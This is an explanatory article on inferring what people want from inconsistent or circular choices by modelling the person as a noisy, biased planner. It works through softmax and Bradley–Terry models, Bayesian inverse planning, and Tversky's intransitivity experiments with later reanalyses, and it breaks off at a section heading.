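# Learning what people want from inconsistent answers by modelling the person as a noisy, imperfect planner

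## From a person's answers to a distribution over rewards

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose or say. Most methods in economics, psychology and machine learning assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. But people contradict themselves, sometimes by accident and sometimes in ways that follow a pattern. One response is to model the person as a planner who makes mistakes, then use Bayes' rule to infer which wants could have produced the answers. The result is a probability distribution over possible wants, which stays wide where the answers leave room for doubt.

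Suppose Nadia is looking for a flat, and a friend asks her to compare three of them two at a time. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These answers form a cycle, which breaks transitivity, the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No ranking can fit all three answers. If r is a number for how much she wants each flat, then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) must all hold, which would make r(A) greater than itself. Of the six possible rankings, three (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) agree with two of her answers and the other three agree with only one, so a friend who insists on a ranking has to throw out an answer and has no grounds for choosing which.

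### Reward, planner and noise

Nadia's circular answers can be explained by treating them as the product of a reward function and a planner, rather than as direct reports of a ranking. Her reward function gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it (economists usually say "utility"). Her planner is the process, errors included, that turns her reward and her beliefs into choices or answers. If the planner is error-prone enough, her answers can go in a circle even though her reward function ranks the outcomes consistently.

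The simplest error-prone planner is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(choose i) = exp(β r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β r(j))

The noise parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at large β it is nearly perfect, so the name is a little perverse: more β means less noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write α for the same quantity. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and is still the starting point for work such as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026):

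P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in reward. At β = 1, Nadia picks the better of two flats about 73% of the time when their rewards differ by one point, and about 95% of the time when they differ by three.

Economists derive the same formula differently. In their version, each time Nadia compares two flats, she adds a fresh random error to the reward of each and picks the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), her choice probabilities are exactly those above, with β equal to one over the spread of the errors. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) sets out this interpretation. Nadia doesn't need to calculate exponentials to choose this way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making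 in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a quite different kind of imperfect reasoning can produce the same pattern of choices.

Softmax errors are most common where little is at stake. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, describes a hiker choosing a path near a steep drop. A softmax hiker dawdles and takes inefficient turns on safe ground but rarely steps off the edge, like a person who "pulls themself together" when it matters.

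If the flats are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Nadia, β = 1, and her answers are independent, this planner gives her cycle a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 0.06. At β = 3 the probability falls to about 0.002. If she likes all three flats equally, it rises to 1/8. This is the maximum for any rewards and any β, because the three reward differences sum to zero, so making one answer more likely makes the other two together less likely by a larger factor. A single cycle is therefore mild evidence that she hardly minds which flat she gets, or that she is answering carelessly. But a softmax planner with a fixed reward would produce the same cycle five times running less than once in 30,000 attempts, so if that happened, it would be sensible to conclude that Nadia has some other planner.

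### Bayes' rule over pairs

The friend sees the answers and nothing else. Both the reward and the planner are hidden, so the inference has to run over pairs of them:

P(reward, planner | answers) ∝ P(answers | reward, planner) × P(reward, planner)

The last term is the prior, the friend's belief about each pair before hearing anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward and that planner would give those answers. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one over all pairs, is the posterior, the belief afterwards. If the friend only cares what Nadia wants, and not how she muddles her way to an answer, the last step is to sum over planners:

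P(reward | answers) = Σ P(reward, planner | answers), summing over all planners

Evans and colleagues model a person as a planner with a reward function, beliefs about the world, a type of bias (possibly none), a bias strength, and a noise parameter. They infer all five together.

Suppose Nadia says on Monday that she prefers A to B, and on Tuesday that she prefers B to A. The friend considers two rewards, gives them equal prior probability, and fixes β at 1.

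| | Reward 1: A = 2, B = 0 | Reward 2: A = 0, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of Monday's answer (A over B) | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Probability of Tuesday's answer (B over A) | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| Both answers | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| Posterior | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Nadia's two contradictory answers still change the friend's beliefs, because the candidate rewards differ in how strongly they favour one flat. Under Reward 1, Nadia likes A much better, and someone with a strong preference rarely contradicts herself. Under Reward 2, the flats are closer in value, so a contradiction is less surprising.

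The result depends heavily on β. Repeating the calculation with β = 3 lowers the posterior probability of Reward 1 from 0.35 to 0.05. A friend who doesn't know β can give the two values equal prior probability, calculate the posterior for all four pairs of reward and β, and sum over β. This gives Reward 1 a probability of 0.31, which is much closer to 0.35 than to 0.05 because the contradiction is also evidence about the planner. A person with β = 3 rarely reverses herself, so the probability of β = 3 falls from 0.50 to 0.14.

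### The same calculation as a program

Calculating by hand is impractical when there are many possible rewards or the planner looks several steps ahead. Researchers then write the model as a probabilistic program, which makes random draws and lets a user infer its hidden inputs by conditioning on observed outputs. The program for Nadia's case is about ten lines long.

```
function model():
    reward = draw from the prior over rewards
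    beta   = draw from the prior over noise levels
    for each question (X, Y) and its real_answer:
        p = 1 / (1 + exp(-beta * (reward[X] - reward[Y])))
        answer = X with probability p, otherwise Y
        condition(answer == real_answer)
    return (reward, beta)

posterior = Infer(model)
```

This program simulates an imaginary Nadia. It picks a reward and a noise level for her, then simulates her answers to the questions. The `condition` line turns the simulation into an inference. The simplest version of `Infer` runs the model a million times and discards every run in which the simulated answers differ from the real ones. The pairs of reward and β in the remaining runs are a sample from the posterior. Better algorithms need less computation, and a language such as WebPPL, which is built on JavaScript, includes them. For small problems, WebPPL can enumerate every possibility,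 as Evans and colleagues do on a grid of values.

WebPPL also has `factor(x)`, which adds x to a run's log-probability instead of keeping or rejecting the run as `condition` does. A program can use it to implement softmax choice by drawing an action at random, then calling `factor` with β times the action's expected reward. The planner is therefore also an inference, and it runs inside the observer's inference.

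Goodman and Tenenbaum's online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* gives an example of the nesting. Sally is at a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel nine times in ten and a cookie otherwise. Button b is broken and gives either with equal probability. Sally presses b. The program assigns probability 0.7 to her wanting a cookie, even though b favours neither snack, because she would probably have pressed a if she had wanted a bagel. The evidence a choice provides depends on the alternatives, so if both buttons gave cookies nine times in ten, pressing b would reveal nothing about which snack she wanted.

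The model is easy to adapt because the planner takes up only two lines of Nadia's program, the ones that compute p and draw the answer. A researcher who thinks Nadia plans badly in a particular way can replace those lines with a procedure that plans badly in the same way, and leave the rest unchanged.

### Where the method comes from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced to machine learning the problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour in a known environment. They found that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy, and they favoured rewards that most clearly distinguished the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned a probability to every reward in the set. Their likelihood is a softmax over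 the long-run value of each action, which allows for mistakes, though they treated the noise parameter as known and assumed that the person's way of acting never changed. Meanwhile, psychologists were studying how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer inverts a model of approximately rational planning, and they found that such models predicted people's guesses about where animated figures in a maze were heading. "Inverse planning" is now the usual name for inferring reward and beliefs by inverting a model of planning. Evans (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Computational Models for Inferring Preferences*, combined these approaches and replaced the near-perfect planner with ones that have false beliefs and changeable plans. The 2016 paper and the online book grew out of that line of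 work. Economists had worked on a parallel approach for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at the same softmax probabilities. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips.

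### Four ways to be inconsistent

At least four different things could have produced Nadia's third answer, C over A, and each belongs in a different part of the program.

It may have been a random slip, which is the kind of error β models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a limit of discernibility, where two options are so close in value that a person can't tell them apart and a forced choice between them comes out at random. The paper also offers an alternative in which the person may decline to rank the options, which would have prevented Nadia's cycle.

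It may have been a systematic planning error. Perhaps Nadia always overrates the flat she visited last, and she had just come from C. Such an error is predictable, so it calls for a different rule in the line that computes p, and lowering β is a poor substitute. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* points out that people who make large errors in one domain don't necessarily act randomly in others. Someone who always plans to finish assignments early and always finishes at the deadline may still choose lunch reliably, and a single low β would wrongly predict near-random behaviour in both.

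A false belief could also produce an odd choice. Nadia may think flat C has a lift when it doesn't, so the program has to evaluate the flat she imagines rather than the real one. In the vending machine example, suppose the machine works properly, with button a giving bagels and button b giving cookies, and Sally says she wants a cookie but presses a. Goodman and Tenenbaum's program compares a Sally who knows how the machine works with one who presses at random. If the two are equally likely at first, her choice lowers the probability that she knows how it works to one in six. The observer in this example already knows what she wants. When her wants and beliefs are both uncertain, an odd choice can be evidence against the observer's guess about either.

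Finally, what Nadia wants may have changed. She took a job around the corner from C between the second and third questions, so the program should allow her reward to change between questions. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be moving erratically, or have changed her mind, or have finished one errand and started another. Their models include a prior under which goals can switch midway, which was unusual. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumed that their way of choosing stays fixed over time.

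The friend cannot tell these apart from three answers, but might be able to with more questions. If the friend asks about C and A again next week, Nadia will often correct a slip, but she will tend to repeat a planning error under the same conditions. A false belief should go away once somebody tells her there is no lift. A real change should last until something else changes her.

### When a pattern passes for noise

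Most methods account for random slips but not systematic biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes optimal behaviour plus decision noise. Unmodelled biases can reverse the inferred preferences, not just make them less precise.

The standard example is a smoker. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes Fred, who smokes every day, has tried several times to quit, and still wants to. He knows all about the health effects and the cravings, so false beliefs don't explain his smoking. Suppose an observer sees Fred smoke on 29 of 30 days. The Bradley–Terry model fits this best when β times the reward difference between smoking and abstaining is ln 29, or about 3.4. The observer would then conclude that Fred strongly prefers smoking to abstaining.

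Under this planner, noise cannot plausibly explain Fred's record if he wants to abstain. At β = 0 he would smoke half the time, and any β above zero makes him more likely to choose the option he wants more, so he would smoke at most half the time on average. If he prefers abstaining, his record therefore has a probability of at most one half to the thirtieth power, which is more than ten million times lower than its probability if he prefers smoking. Every further cigarette raises the probability of the wrong conclusion, that he prefers smoking.

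The model of the planner can also include cravings, which add to the pull of a cigarette at the moment of choice but aren't part of what Fred wants. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2 in favour of abstaining and a craving worth 5.4 predict the record exactly as well as a reward difference of 3.4 in favour of smoking and no craving. We can't tell from the smoking record alone which explanation is right, an instance of the general result that choices alone don't determine the reward. The rest of Fred's behaviour can help. He buys nicotine patches and throws his cigarettes away, which a contented smoker has little reason to do.

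Evans and colleagues conclude that a model may predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values. Both accounts of Fred predict that he will smoke tomorrow, but they have different implications for whether a helpful assistant should fetch him a cigarette.

One partial remedy is to keep the softmax planner but vary its noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with training language models on human comparisons, proposes a lower β for answers that a bias has probably distorted, so that they count for less. But as long as β stays above zero, those answers still count in favour of whatever the person picked. With this method, Fred's smoking is weaker evidence that he wants to smoke, but it never counts as a lapse.

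How much a richer planner changes the inference is easier to see with a deadline. In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* someone has a tedious task to do, puts it off every day, and does it at the last possible moment. The work costs 1 point, finishing earns an unknown reward, and each day's delay shaves a little off it. A perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. The book compares two observers. One assumes a softmax planner. The other also allows hyperbolic discounting, in which a person weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), so that today's effort looms large and tomorrow's looks manageable. (This is the bias that Evans and colleagues use to explain a walker who gives in to a donut shop.)

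With two days left, the softmax observer is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough about the task to do it, and puts the chance of a last-minute finish at 0.005. The observer that allows for discounting puts it at about 0.2. This is no higher because the person might be rational and not care, or might discount so steeply that even the last day isn't close enough to get them to work. When the person then does the work, the softmax observer has to conclude that the reward was large all along and that the person is extremely noisy, since nothing else in that model explains passing up a good option day after day. The observer that allows for discounting also raises its estimate of the reward, but hardly changes its estimate of the noise.

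## Choices between gambles that go in a circle

Nadia gave three answers, too few to tell a slip from a habit. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) collected far more by asking people to compare the same gambles repeatedly. He designed the gambles to detect one particular way of choosing. Researchers still disagree about whether his volunteers had circular preferences, mostly because they disagree about what kind of planner produced the answers.

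### Tversky's experiments

The main experiment used five gambles. Each pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list raises the chance of winning by 1/24, lowers the payoff by 25 cents, and raises the expected value. Tversky printed the payoff on each card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The black part grows by 15 degrees with each step, a difference that is easy to overlook.

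Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who mostly chose the higher payoff when two gambles were neighbours on the list but preferred e to a. They returned once a week for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over that period. Tversky mixed in other gambles to stop them from remembering their earlier answers, and they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

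Nobody answers the same question identically 20 times, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2

Six of the eight students broke this condition, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his test rejected it at the .05 level for five of them. But he used a standard chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) uses a corrected test and rejects the condition for three of the eight (Subjects 1, 3 and 6).

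In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again kept only the students who showed signs of the pattern, 15 this time, and built sets of applicants to suit them. About 31% of the triples in these students' answers were circular. He expected 20% if weak stochastic transitivity held and 30% under the rule he had in mind.

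### How a sensible rule goes in a circle

Tversky's rule is the lexicographic semiorder. The person first compares the options on the most important attribute and chooses the better one if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the person treats them as tied on that attribute and compares them on the next. For these gambles, suppose the chance of winning comes first and differences of up to 2/24 count as ties.

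1. Gambles a and b differ by 1/24, which is a tie, so the person goes by payoff and takes a.
2. For the same reason the person takes b over c, c over d, and d over e.
3. Gambles a and e differ by 4/24, which is not a tie, so the person goes by the chance of winning and takes e.

The person now chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. The person ignores each small difference on its own, but together they add up to one too large to ignore. With this threshold, five of the ten possible triples of gambles are circular. With a threshold of 1/24 or 3/24, three are circular, and with 4/24 none are, because the person always chooses by payoff.

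Subject 1's majority choices match the rule with a threshold of 2/24 on all ten pairs. Subject 4 described the rule in an interview, saying he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The rule is easy to recognise outside the laboratory. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering for $78 because that seems negligible next to the price of the car, then adds a radio and power brakes for the same reason. The car now costs $2,593, and he would rather have the simple one. Economists worry about circular preferences like his because a trader could in principle keep taking money from someone who has them. A person who owns x and prefers y to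 x, z to y and x to z should be willing to pay a little for each swap. After three swaps they own x again and have less money.

The semiorder is an extreme case of a broader kind of planner, which takes the difference between two options on each attribute, rescales it, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this planner is transitive only if the rescaling is linear, in which case it makes the same choices as a planner that scores each option separately. With two attributes, it is transitive only if the two rescaling functions are identical apart from a change of units. A planner that scores each option separately and then compares the scores can produce a cycle only through noise or a change in the scores.

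### What a Bradley–Terry planner allows

The Bradley–Terry model is a planner of that last kind, and it puts a tight limit on cycles. Because its log-odds are scaled differences in reward, every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign as we go around a cycle of three:

β(r(A) − r(B)) + β(r(B) − r(C)) + β(r(C) − r(A)) = 0

So the log-odds sum to zero for any rewards and any β. The same holds for a cycle of any length. If the logs of the odds sum to zero, the odds multiply to one, which means that

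P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

The left side is the probability of one circular pattern of answers, and the right side is the probability of the reverse pattern. Under Bradley–Terry, the two patterns are always equally likely.

The limit of 1/8 on Nadia's cycle falls to 1/32 for a cycle of five options. The product of the two equal probabilities has one factor of the form p(1 − p) for each pair of options, and no such factor can exceed 1/4.

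A person whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model will produce some cycles if they answer enough questions, but about as many in each direction. A strong tendency to cycle in one direction must therefore come from something other than the model's random noise.

### Two planners for the same answers

Subject 1 chose a over b on 75% of trials, b over c on 85%, c over d on 80%, d over e on 85%, and e over a on 85%. The log-odds are 1.10, 1.73, 1.39, 1.73 and 1.73, which sum to about 7.7, whereas under a Bradley–Terry model they would sum to zero. If we drew one answer at random from each of the five pairs, we would get the full cycle 37% of the time, more than ten times the Bradley–Terry maximum of about 3%. We would get the reverse cycle about once in 6,000 draws.

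We can also compare planners by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a planner assigns to all the answers together. Higher is better, and a coin toss scores −69.3 on these 100 choices. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry planner scores −69.0, which is barely better. It can't favour the gamble chosen more often in every pair of the cycle, so its probabilities stay between 43% and 53%. A semiorder planner that slips on 18% of trials scores about −47. It makes the observed answers roughly three billion times more probable than the Bradley–Terry planner does, with fewer adjustable numbers.

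The comparison is unfair, though, because these five pairs were picked out of ten for forming the cycle. On all 200 of Subject 1's choices, Bradley–Terry scores −138.2, against −138.6 for the coin. A semiorder planner with a threshold of 2/24 and a slip rate of 28% scores about −119. The slip rate is higher than on the five pairs, but the gap between the planners is almost as large. The comparison still somewhat favours the semiorder planner, since its threshold was chosen after looking at the answers, but choosing among only a few thresholds can't account for a gap of about 20.

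Bradley–Terry does so badly because, when every pair comes up equally often, its fit depends only on how often the person chose each option in total. Each gamble appeared in 80 of Subject 1's choices, and the totals for a to e were 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40. An observer using this planner would conclude that Subject 1 hardly preferred any gamble to another and was more or less guessing, even though Subject 1 chose e over a in 17 of 20 trials.

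### What does Subject 1 want?

The semiorder describes how Subject 1 chooses, but at least two quite different rewards are compatible with it.

Perhaps Subject 1 wants as much money as possible on average, and so would rank e first and a last. If Subject 1 doesn't notice a difference of 15 or 30 degrees on the disc, the two gambles seem equally likely to pay, and taking the bigger prize is the right way to maximise expected money. On this account, the choices of a over b, b over c and so on are mistakes of perception, and only the choice of e over a reflects the reward.

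Alternatively, Subject 1 may care most about the size of the prize and rank gamble a first. The choices between neighbouring gambles would then reflect what Subject 1 wants, and choosing e over a would be a mistake, made because the large difference in the odds distracts from the prize. Both accounts predict the same answers to all ten questions, with the same slips. But someone buying Subject 1 a ticket should buy e if the first account is right and a if the second is.

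More data of the same kind won't settle this, because of the general limits on inferring reward from choices, but changing the display might. If Tversky had printed the odds as numbers and Subject 1 had switched to e throughout, overlooked odds would be the natural explanation. Tversky did try other spacings on 36 new students. With his original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion for a cycle, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the odds. That fits the idea that people overlook small differences, but a prize-lover distracted by large differences would respond in much the same way.

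Asking people about their inconsistent choices helps only a little. Most of Tversky's participants said that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that they hadn't been. One student from the second experiment said, after seeing the record of their choices, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." The remark is a good reason to treat the cycle as a fault in the planner rather than part of what the student wants, but it doesn't identify which answer was the mistake. When Tversky explained the semiorder, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

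### The advisor with three classrooms

Another explanation of the cycle involves no mistakes. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober accept that a person's majority choices can go in a circle but deny that this shows a circular preference.

In one example, a graduate student named Jim meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two places to meet. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim begins to doubt her rationality. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on each day, but combining the three rankings produces a circle, just as three voters with consistent rankings can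 produce a circular majority.

Their mixture model generalises the story. At any moment the person has some transitive ranking and follows it without error, but the ranking may differ from one moment to the next:

P(x over y) = the total probability of all rankings that put x above y

In terms of reward and planner, the planner here is perfect and the reward moves around. The model is not empty, because it restricts the choice probabilities. If x is above y with probability P(xy), and y is above z with probability P(yz), then both must hold at once with probability at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1. Whenever both hold, x is above z. So P(xz) must be at least that large, which gives the triangle inequality:

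P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

For up to five options, the model holds if and only if every inequality of this form holds. Jim's advisor just satisfies them, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student, Bob, has an advisor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. This advisor's majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could have produced these percentages.

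Anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model also satisfies the triangle inequality, because adding random errors to the rewards amounts to drawing a random ranking. But someone can satisfy the inequality without fitting Bradley–Terry. Jim's advisor fits the mixture model, but the log-odds around her cycle sum to 2.1, and Bradley–Terry requires them to sum to zero.

Now take Subject 1's answers for a, c and e. Subject 1 chose a over c on 70% of trials, c over e on 60%, and a over e on 15%:

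0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15

This is above 1, but someone whose true probabilities satisfied the inequality could easily have produced these answers by chance. Each figure comes from only 20 answers, so it is typically off by about 0.1. Combining the three gives a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the excess of 0.15.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together. Six of Tversky's eight students had proportions outside the allowed region. Subject 1 broke six of the 20 inequalities, but by so little that the p-value was .34. Only Subject 3 clearly failed (p = .01), and Subject 6 was borderline (p = .05). Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that even Subject 3's failure might be due to chance, since Tversky had screened 18 people to find these eight.

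This test can fail to reject the mixture model even when the model is false. Suppose someone follows a circular rule on three gambles and slips with probability s. The left side of the inequality is then (1 − s) + (1 − s) − s, or 2 − 3s, which exceeds 1 only if s is below one third. Someone who slips more often than that would satisfy the inequality even with unlimited data. At the slip rate of 28% that best fits Subject 1, the expected value is 1.16, almost exactly what Tversky observed for a, c and e. So Subject 1's answers are about what we'd expect from a noisy semiorder, but are also within sampling error of a mixture of sensible rankings.

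### Slips and changes of mind

Weak stochastic transitivity attributes a person's contradictory answers to errors in reporting one fixed preference, while the mixture model attributes them to changing preferences that are reported without error (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*). Real people probably have changing preferences and also make errors.

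In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) allows both and argues that proportions for separate pairs can mislead in either direction. A person might always rank X above Y above Z, but choose wrongly 10% of the time on the two neighbouring pairs and 30% of the time on X against Z. The choice probabilities are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as Bob's advisor's, so a person with one unchanging ranking can fail the triangle inequality. Conversely, someone might follow one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and a ranking the rest of the time. This person passes both tests despite having circular preferences two thirds of the time.

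Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice in the same short session. His true-and-error model assumes that real preferences don't change within a session, so it treats any reversal as a slip. If each answer has probability e of being a slip, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A person who reverses 18% of the time therefore has a slip rate of 10%. Given the slip rates, the model can estimate how often each complete pattern of real preferences occurs, including the two circular patterns, which would never occur if real preferences were transitive.

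The stimuli came from Butler and Pogrebna, who had designed gambles to produce circular choices in people who pick whichever option is more likely to pay more. In one set, the prize depends on whether a red, white or blue marble is drawn. X pays 15, 15 or 3 dollars, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Twenty-two students went through 30 sessions with four such sets. Most had transitive preferences most of the time, but seven showed statistically significant cycles at least some of the time, and about 14% of all preference patterns were circular.

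The older tests can miss circular preferences, as they do for one of those seven students. This student often ranked Y above X above Z in the early sessions, then gave the same circular pattern on every set, both times, for the last eight sessions. Yet the student's choice proportions, pooled over the whole experiment, satisfy the triangle inequality on all four sets. The tests on proportions also assume that answers are independent draws, which was not true for 18 of the 22 students. Students' answers matched more often between sessions that were closer together, as we would expect if preferences drift.

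The true-and-error model fitted three of the 22 students poorly, including the one just described, and it can't detect a change of mind within a session. But it takes into account when people answered, and the order of their answers provides much of the evidence about whether they made a mistake or changed their minds.

### Do the cycles replicate?

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening. They updated the payoffs to between $22.40 and $28.00 and added two sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student made 818 choices. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, on both cash sets but not on the non-cash set. The researchers also simulated 1,000 people whose probabilities lay at random outside the allowed region, and their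 test caught about 77% of them. That rate is a weaker guide to how often the test would catch someone like Subject 1, who would sit close to the boundary.

Birnbaum reports two other searches for semiorder cycles, one with 1,405 participants and one with 136, which found very few people who violated transitivity systematically. On this evidence, the semiorder does not describe how most people choose between gambles, though it or something like it may describe a minority.

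Ranyard and colleagues think a similar planner does. They re-examined Tversky's experiment and four replications. Their planner compares gambles attribute by attribute, as the semiorder does, but has no sharp threshold. Its log-odds of choosing the higher payoff fall steadily as the gambles get further apart on the list. The difference is easy to see in Subject 1's answers.

| Steps apart on the list | Subject 1 chose the higher payoff | Semiorder with 28% slips | Gradual planner |
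|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 72% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 28% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 28% | 20% |

The gradual planner raises the log-likelihood of the 200 choices from about −119 to about −113. Subject 1 may have given small differences in the odds less weight than large ones, rather than ignoring them.

Across the three studies that didn't screen people beforehand, the planner that best explained the data broke both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality for 19 of 77 participants, none of them from the Illinois experiment. The more persuasive evidence comes from four of the five studies, where the team predicted who would show cycles in the main data from other choices the same people had made, in a screening session or under different conditions. Cycles appeared in 19 of the 29 people expected to show them, but in only 4 of the 31 others. Pure noise in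 those other choices would not have predicted cycles in the main data.

The number of people whose choices count as circular still depends heavily on which planners are considered. The clearest example is a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and others, which classified 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive on a descriptive index. Brown and colleagues reanalysed the same choices with four planners and an unrestricted alternative. They assigned seven people to models that allow cycles and 14 to transitive models, and left nine undecided. Ranyard and colleagues also analysed these choices, but included the gradual planner, and found 11 people whose best model broke both conditions.

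Birnbaum also objects to planners that look only at differences. Such a planner would ignore anything the two options have in common. If two gambles offer their main prizes with the same probability, lowering that probability from 95% to 10% in both would not change its choice. He reports that people's choices often do change, even among the few people who show cycles. So the gradual planner is probably a good summary of how some people handle Tversky's gambles but a poor general theory of how they choose.

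### Why a circular rule might be worth having

A planner can limit its effort without choosing in circles. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) models a person who has many slightly different impressions of what money is worth, samples a few of them, and stops sampling once confident enough to choose. This planner is noisy and limits how much it thinks, but its choices still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. It uses each sampled impression to score both gambles, whereas the planners that go in circles compare one attribute at a time.

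Tversky suggested that when judgments take effort or are prone to error, comparing options one attribute at a time could work better than scoring each option separately, even though it sometimes leads to cycles. Tsetsos and colleagues developed a version of this idea in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016). In the process they call selective integration, a person compares two options one piece of information at a time. The person gives less weight to the value of whichever option is worse on that piece, then adds it to that option's running total.

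Suppose Nadia scores flats on light, size and location. Flat A gets 3, 1 and 2, flat B gets 2, 3 and 1, and flat C gets 1, 2 and 3. All three total 6, so she should be indifferent. But suppose that when she compares two flats, she halves the lower score on each attribute. Against B, flat A now totals 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, and B totals 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5, so she prefers A. By the same arithmetic she prefers B to C, and C to A. This cycle doesn't leave her with a worse flat, because all three are equally good.

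Halving the losing scores helps Nadia when one flat is better. Suppose flat D scores 6, 5 and 4, and flat E scores 5, 4 and 3. The totals are 15 and 12, a difference of 3. If Nadia halves the losing scores, E's total drops to 6 and the difference grows to 9. Now suppose her memory or attention adds random noise to the difference after she has formed the totals, with a standard deviation of 5. The noise is less likely to reverse the larger difference, so halving raises her chance of picking the better flat from about 73% to about 96%.

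The rule can also make choices worse. A flat that is outstanding on one attribute and slightly worse on the other two loses some of its lead, and with other numbers it would lose the comparison. Selective integration therefore helps only if late noise is large enough and such cases are rare enough. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, and that options arranged in a circle like Nadia's flats produced violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

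If Nadia chooses this way, a Bradley–Terry observer who sees her repeat the same cycle many times will correctly infer that she values the three flats about equally. But the observer will also attribute her answers to guessing, and so will expect her to choose between D and E far less reliably than she does.

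## A walker who gives in to temptation

Nadia contradicted herself when choosing among three flats, but people can also contradict themselves with only two options if time passes between their answers. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but many of them switch when day 30 arrives and they can have the $100 immediately. The two sums haven't changed, so a fixed reward function can't explain the switch on its own, and random mistakes would not all go in the same direction. Evans and colleagues wrote a planner that reverses its choices in this way and simulated it walking through a small town to find lunch. They then worked out what an observer could learn about its preferences from its route.

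### Why the preference reverses

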